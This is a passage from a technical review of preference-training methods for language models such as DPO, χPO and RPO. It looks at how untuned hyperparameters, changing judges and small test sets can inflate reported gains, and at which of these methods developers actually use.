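The maximum guaranteed gain is about 2.8 with 1,000 comparisons (at a C of roughly 330) and about 4.0 with 100,000 (at a C of roughly 20,000). A hundred times as much data raises it by only about 40%, and for large n it grows like √(log n). The theory is compatible with what Aouad and colleagues measured, but they did not use a pessimistic method, so their experiment doesn't show that pessimism caused this growth.

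A direct test looks feasible at the scale of the existing experiments. Researchers could label pairs of responses from a 1-billion-parameter model by sampling preferences from Bradley-Terry probabilities under a gold reward, instead of always preferring the higher score, and train χPO on 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 comparisons. They could compare it with the policy that returns the best of 16 samples by gold reward, which has a coverage coefficient of about 8. If χPO's bound describes its behavior, the shortfall against this policy should roughly halve at each step, provided they tune β each time. To vary coverage, they could keep the dataset size fixed and compare with the best of 64 samples, which has a coefficient of about 32. The shortfall should then roughly double. The bound gives only an upper limit, so a faster decline would be consistent with it, while a shortfall that stopped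 shrinking would mean at least one of the assumptions had failed.

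## How large are the gains against well-tuned baselines, and do developers use these methods?

Against well-tuned baselines, most of the gains are a few percentage points or less. Other researchers who tested χPO and RPO found smaller gains or none. The large controlled comparisons of 2025 and 2026 left out the methods derived from theory, so nobody has measured them under equal conditions. Developers do use one of the techniques, adding an SFT loss to DPO, but they have published only practical reasons for it and don't cite a theoretical guarantee.

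### What can inflate a gain

An untuned penalty weight can create a large gain on its own. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, proposed a version of DPO that adjusts β during training. They trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback from five starting values of β. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores in percent:

| Starting β | DPO | LSC-DPO | Difference |
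|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 22.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 19.1 | 10.4 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 15.3 | 7.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 8.6 |

The gain is 10.4 points when the methods are compared only at β = 0.1, a common default, but 3.5 points when each uses its best value. DPO scored poorly at the larger values because a strong penalty and a single pass through the data barely changed the supervised starting model, which scored 6.8%, and not because of overoptimization. The 3.5-point gain may still be an overestimate, because DPO might have done better with β below 0.01, the smallest value tested.

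The learning rate matters as well. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and β. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 Elo points, so the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the supervised starting model was 176 points, and the worst combinations fell below the starting model. On the same scale, RPO's pooled win rate of 55% against DPO corresponds to about 35 points. The models and judges differ, but a poor choice of settings could easily hide a gain of that size or create a false one.

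Copying settings from another paper doesn't solve this, because Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings did not carry over reliably between model sizes or datasets. Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss also worked badly. On a scale where 0 is the best combination of settings and 1 the worst, that choice averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks, and for the smallest model it was the worst combination. Stopping each candidate run after 20 to 30% of training worked better and took less compute, since the scores at that point already helped predict the final ranking.

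Other problems are easier to spot in a results table:

| Problem | Sign in a results table | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned penalty weight | One β for every method, or baseline settings from another paper | LSC-DPO's lead over DPO is 10.4 points at β = 0.1 and 3.5 at the best β |
| Final checkpoints | A fixed number of epochs and no score for the baseline at its peak | At β = 0.05, χPO led DPO by 0.7 points after one epoch and 10.0 after four |
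| Longer responses | The uncorrected win rate rises more than the length-controlled one | RPO's gain with Mistral was 3.7 points before the correction and 2.1 after |
| Small test set | Gains below about two standard errors, or no errors given | RPO's 56% win rate comes from 150 judgments, so its 95% interval is 48 to 64% |
| Model as judge | A single judge, especially one from the same family as the labeler | GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback responses and also judges AlpacaEval 2 |

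Comparing final checkpoints is a fair way to test how well a method tolerates long training, but it is misleading to present the result as a gain in the best quality the method can reach.

A small reported standard deviation can also be wrong. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found after many experiments that a software bug had made training identical for every random seed, so the standard deviations were zero. After the bug was fixed, DPO's scores on one model had a standard deviation of 2 points. Answer formatting can affect scores even more. An untrained model with 3 billion parameters scored 10.7% on GSM8K when the grading program required the exact answer format and 62.9% when it searched the text for the answer. A method that taught the model only the format could therefore appear to improve its mathematics.

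### What remains after tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight methods that train directly on preference pairs. Within each test, all eight started from the same supervised model and used the same data. The researchers tried at least six values of β for each method and, in most cases, three or four learning rates, which took about 651 GPU-days.

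Four of the methods are "pairwise", meaning that the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The other four are "pointwise" and push the two scores up and down separately. These are the results with each method's best settings, in percent:

| Method | Type | TL;DR win rate, 3B model | Arena-Hard score, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 35.6 | 2.6 |
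| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On TL;DR, every method gained more than 50 points over the starting model, and seven of the eight finished within 2.4 points of one another. With 500 test posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals are about ±2 points, too wide to distinguish the four pairwise methods from one another. But all four beat all four pointwise methods, which would have a 1 in 70 chance of happening if the methods were ranked at random. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B.

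The effects of tuning were larger than most of these differences. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, and adding one raised ASFT's TL;DR win rate by 43.4 points. The tuned methods differ by at most 5.4 points on that task.

None of the eight methods comes from the theory of pessimism, but χPO fits the same scheme as a pairwise method with a different score from DPO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues found no consistent benefit from changing the score while keeping the loss pairwise. This suggests that the best results from χPO and DPO would be about equal, as they were in Huang and colleagues' summarization test. Comparing best results can't show whether χPO declines more slowly, which was its main advantage in that test.

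The study also compared ORPO and ASFT with and without an SFT loss, starting from a supervised model. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, ORPO scored 24.1% without the SFT loss and 13.4% with it, while ASFT scored 16.4% without it and 11.4% with it. The extra loss may have been redundant, because the starting model had already trained on the same preferred responses and both methods' own losses reward high probability for those responses. The test did not include DPO with an SFT loss, but the result is evidence against assuming that an SFT loss is harmless in every preference method.

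Li tested a wider range of losses on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, comparing DPO with 19 variants on GSM8K over five runs each. DPO averaged 49.8%, and no variant was significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but its p-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026, so the test could miss a gain of that size and doesn't prove that the methods are equal. The variants included DPOP, which penalizes falling probabilities of preferred responses, but not χPO or RPO.

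The only significant difference was that SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO, and this may be because of its settings. Li kept β at 0.1 for every method, which is a weakness of the design. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests, SimPO did best with a β between 0.5 and 2 and, where they report it, a margin (a second setting in its loss) of half of β. Li's margin was five times β. Yet SimPO came first with a 7-billion-parameter model, at 85.8% compared with DPO's 83.9%, so a ranking from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

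The differences also depended on the task. Across five of the training methods in Li's study, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on the harder MATH problems. The training data came from GSM8K problems, so much of the GSM8K gap may reflect how well the model learned that benchmark's format with each method.

### A newer judge and a reversed result

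Older win rates are also hard to reproduce because the models that judged them don't stay available. OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 preview model that originally judged Arena-Hard, so Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to re-judge eight preference-trained Llama 3 8B models released by the SimPO team. All eight scored below the supervised model they were trained from.

On the original Arena-Hard questions, the starting model scored 26.4%, the DPO model 16.3%, and the other seven models between 7.7% and 22.4%. On the harder questions in the benchmark's second version, the starting model scored 9.2%, the DPO model 2.3%, and the others between 0.5% and 7.4%. These drops are larger than the sampling error. CPO, which adds an SFT loss on the preferred responses, fell the least in both tests. But ORPO also includes this loss and scored below DPO in both, so the results don't show that the loss protected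 CPO.

The cause is unclear. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a very similar model and recipe, and in their test the starting model scored 2.6% and DPO 19.0%. DPO's score is roughly the same in the two studies, while the starting model's is ten times higher in the newer one. GPT-4.1 may give less weight to the qualities that UltraFeedback training adds, such as length or a particular style. Or the newer setup may have generated or scored the starting model's answers incorrectly. Qu and colleagues did not look for the cause. They left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation and did not report a score for LSC-DPO under the new judge.

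Preference training can show gains under newer judges. Mahadik and colleagues used recent open models from the Qwen and Gemma families as judges, and DPO clearly beat its starting model under the Qwen judge. The two judges ranked the settings almost identically for models of 1.7 billion parameters and above, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. The correlation was −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the answers were too similar to tell apart.

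A win rate from 2024 is therefore evidence about what one judge preferred at the time. The re-evaluation did not cover RPO, POWER-DL or HyPO, so it doesn't refute their AlpacaEval gains. But if a change of setup can turn a clear improvement over the starting model into a loss, it could also erase one method's lead of 2 or 3 points over another. Results on math problems that a program checks don't have this weakness, and gold rewards don't either, as long as the researchers release the gold model.

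### The methods side by side

The table covers the methods with comparable figures. Gains are in percentage points unless marked otherwise. A model size in brackets means the gain came from a model of that size rather than the largest one.

| Method | Largest model | Baseline | Judge | Gain | Tests by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | 1B (8B in tests by others) | DPO | GPT-4o | 0.7 at the best setting | 9.4 below DPO to 1.2 above |
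| RLHF with chi-squared penalty | 1.4B | PPO with KL penalty | GPT-4o mini | 1.3 | None known |
| RPO (DPO + SFT loss) | 7B (8B in tests by others) | DPO | GPT-4 | Win rate of 54 to 56% | 3.4 below DPO to 1.8 above |
| Pessimistic reward ensembles | 7B | PPO with one reward model | Gold reward | Win rate of 59 to 63% (1.4B) | Mixed |
| PEPO | 34B | χPO | Llama 3 70B | 4.4 to 5.4 (7B and 8B) | None known |
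| POWER-DL | 8B | DPO | GPT-4 | 4.5 to 13.0 | None known |
| Reward distillation, ensemble | PaLM-2-XS | DPO | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 1.6 | None known |
| HyPO | 8B | DPO | GPT-4 | 2.3 to 6.1 | None known |
| DR-PO | 6.9B | PPO | GPT-4 | 7.9 (2.8B) | None known |
| BSPO | 7B | PPO | GPT-4o | 14.7 | None known |
| Chi-squared sampling | 7B | Best-of-N, N = 8,192 | Answer check | 3.4 to 16.3% with a weak reward model, −0.7 to −10.5% with a strong one | None known |
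| Caution | 3B | Best-of-N at its best N | Answer check | 3.3 | None known |

The figures for chi-squared sampling are on GSM8K and are percentages of the accuracy of a single response.

The largest gains shrink against a stronger baseline. BSPO leads PPO by 14.7 points at the final checkpoints, but PPO's win rate had fallen by then. If each method keeps its better checkpoint, the lead is still a substantial 10.7 points. POWER-DL leads SimPO by only 2.6 to 6.2 points.

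Other teams have tested only three of the twelve methods. The tests of χPO and RPO came from researchers proposing a competing method, who had little reason to tune either one as carefully as their own. For the third method, reward ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues found little benefit from pessimism, while Zhai and colleagues found a clear one.

### What developers use

The SFT loss is the clearest example of developers using these methods. Meta trained Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, with DPO plus an SFT loss on the preferred responses at a weight of 0.2. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the added loss keeps responses in the desired format and stops the preferred ones from becoming less likely. Meta's reasons are practical, and it credits the idea to earlier experimental work rather than a theorem about coverage.

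The timing also suggests that developers did not wait for the theory before using the combined loss. Cho and colleagues trace the loss to an experimental paper by Pang and colleagues on training models to reason (April 2024), Liu and colleagues' RPO paper (May 2024), and NVIDIA's report on its Nemotron-4 340B model (June 2024). Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 show that the technique can run on models at least ten times larger than any in the table, but not that RPO's guarantee holds at that size.

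TRL, an open library from Hugging Face, has offered an SFT loss as an option for DPO since 2024, which makes the technique easy to adopt. Its documentation links to both Pang and colleagues' paper and the RPO paper. Cho and colleagues used TRL for their experiments in 2025 but had to write DPOP themselves because the library didn't include it. The availability of the SFT option doesn't show how many developers use it, and defaults probably have more influence. TRL's default β for DPO has long been 0.1, the value at which DPO scored 8.7% in Qu and colleagues' test.

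At least one released model family uses a method similar to reward ensembles. Google's technical report on Gemma 3 (2025) describes reinforcement learning with weight-averaged reward models, which average the parameters of several trained reward models to produce one. The result is closest to using the mean of an ensemble. It takes less compute than running several models, but it discards their disagreement, which a pessimistic penalty would need.

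Some open recipes have moved away from penalties. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 in 2025 with its data and code. Its training includes a DPO stage followed by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and its developers report that removing the penalty did not cause overoptimization. Li also set the KL weight to zero for online training on GSM8K, where the best online method scored 58.0% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 49.1% for DPO. Both results are consistent with the theory, because a reward has few errors to exploit when a program checks the answers, which leaves pessimism little to correct. The case for a penalty is stronger when the reward comes from a model trained on preferences.

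Open work on DPO has also tried to improve the data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which calls DPO the most widely adopted preference-based approach, held the training procedure fixed and varied the dataset. A smaller mixture, selected using reward scores, outperformed larger individual datasets. Better data could also improve coverage, but the mixture was selected for quality, not by a coverage coefficient.

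No developer of a widely used model has publicly said that it chose a chi-squared penalty, or set a penalty weight, because of a single-policy guarantee. For the largest commercial models, the lack of such a statement is little evidence either way. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards describe preference training only in general terms. They omit the loss functions, the penalty weights and the number of reward models, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies use pessimistic methods, tried and rejected them, or never tested them.
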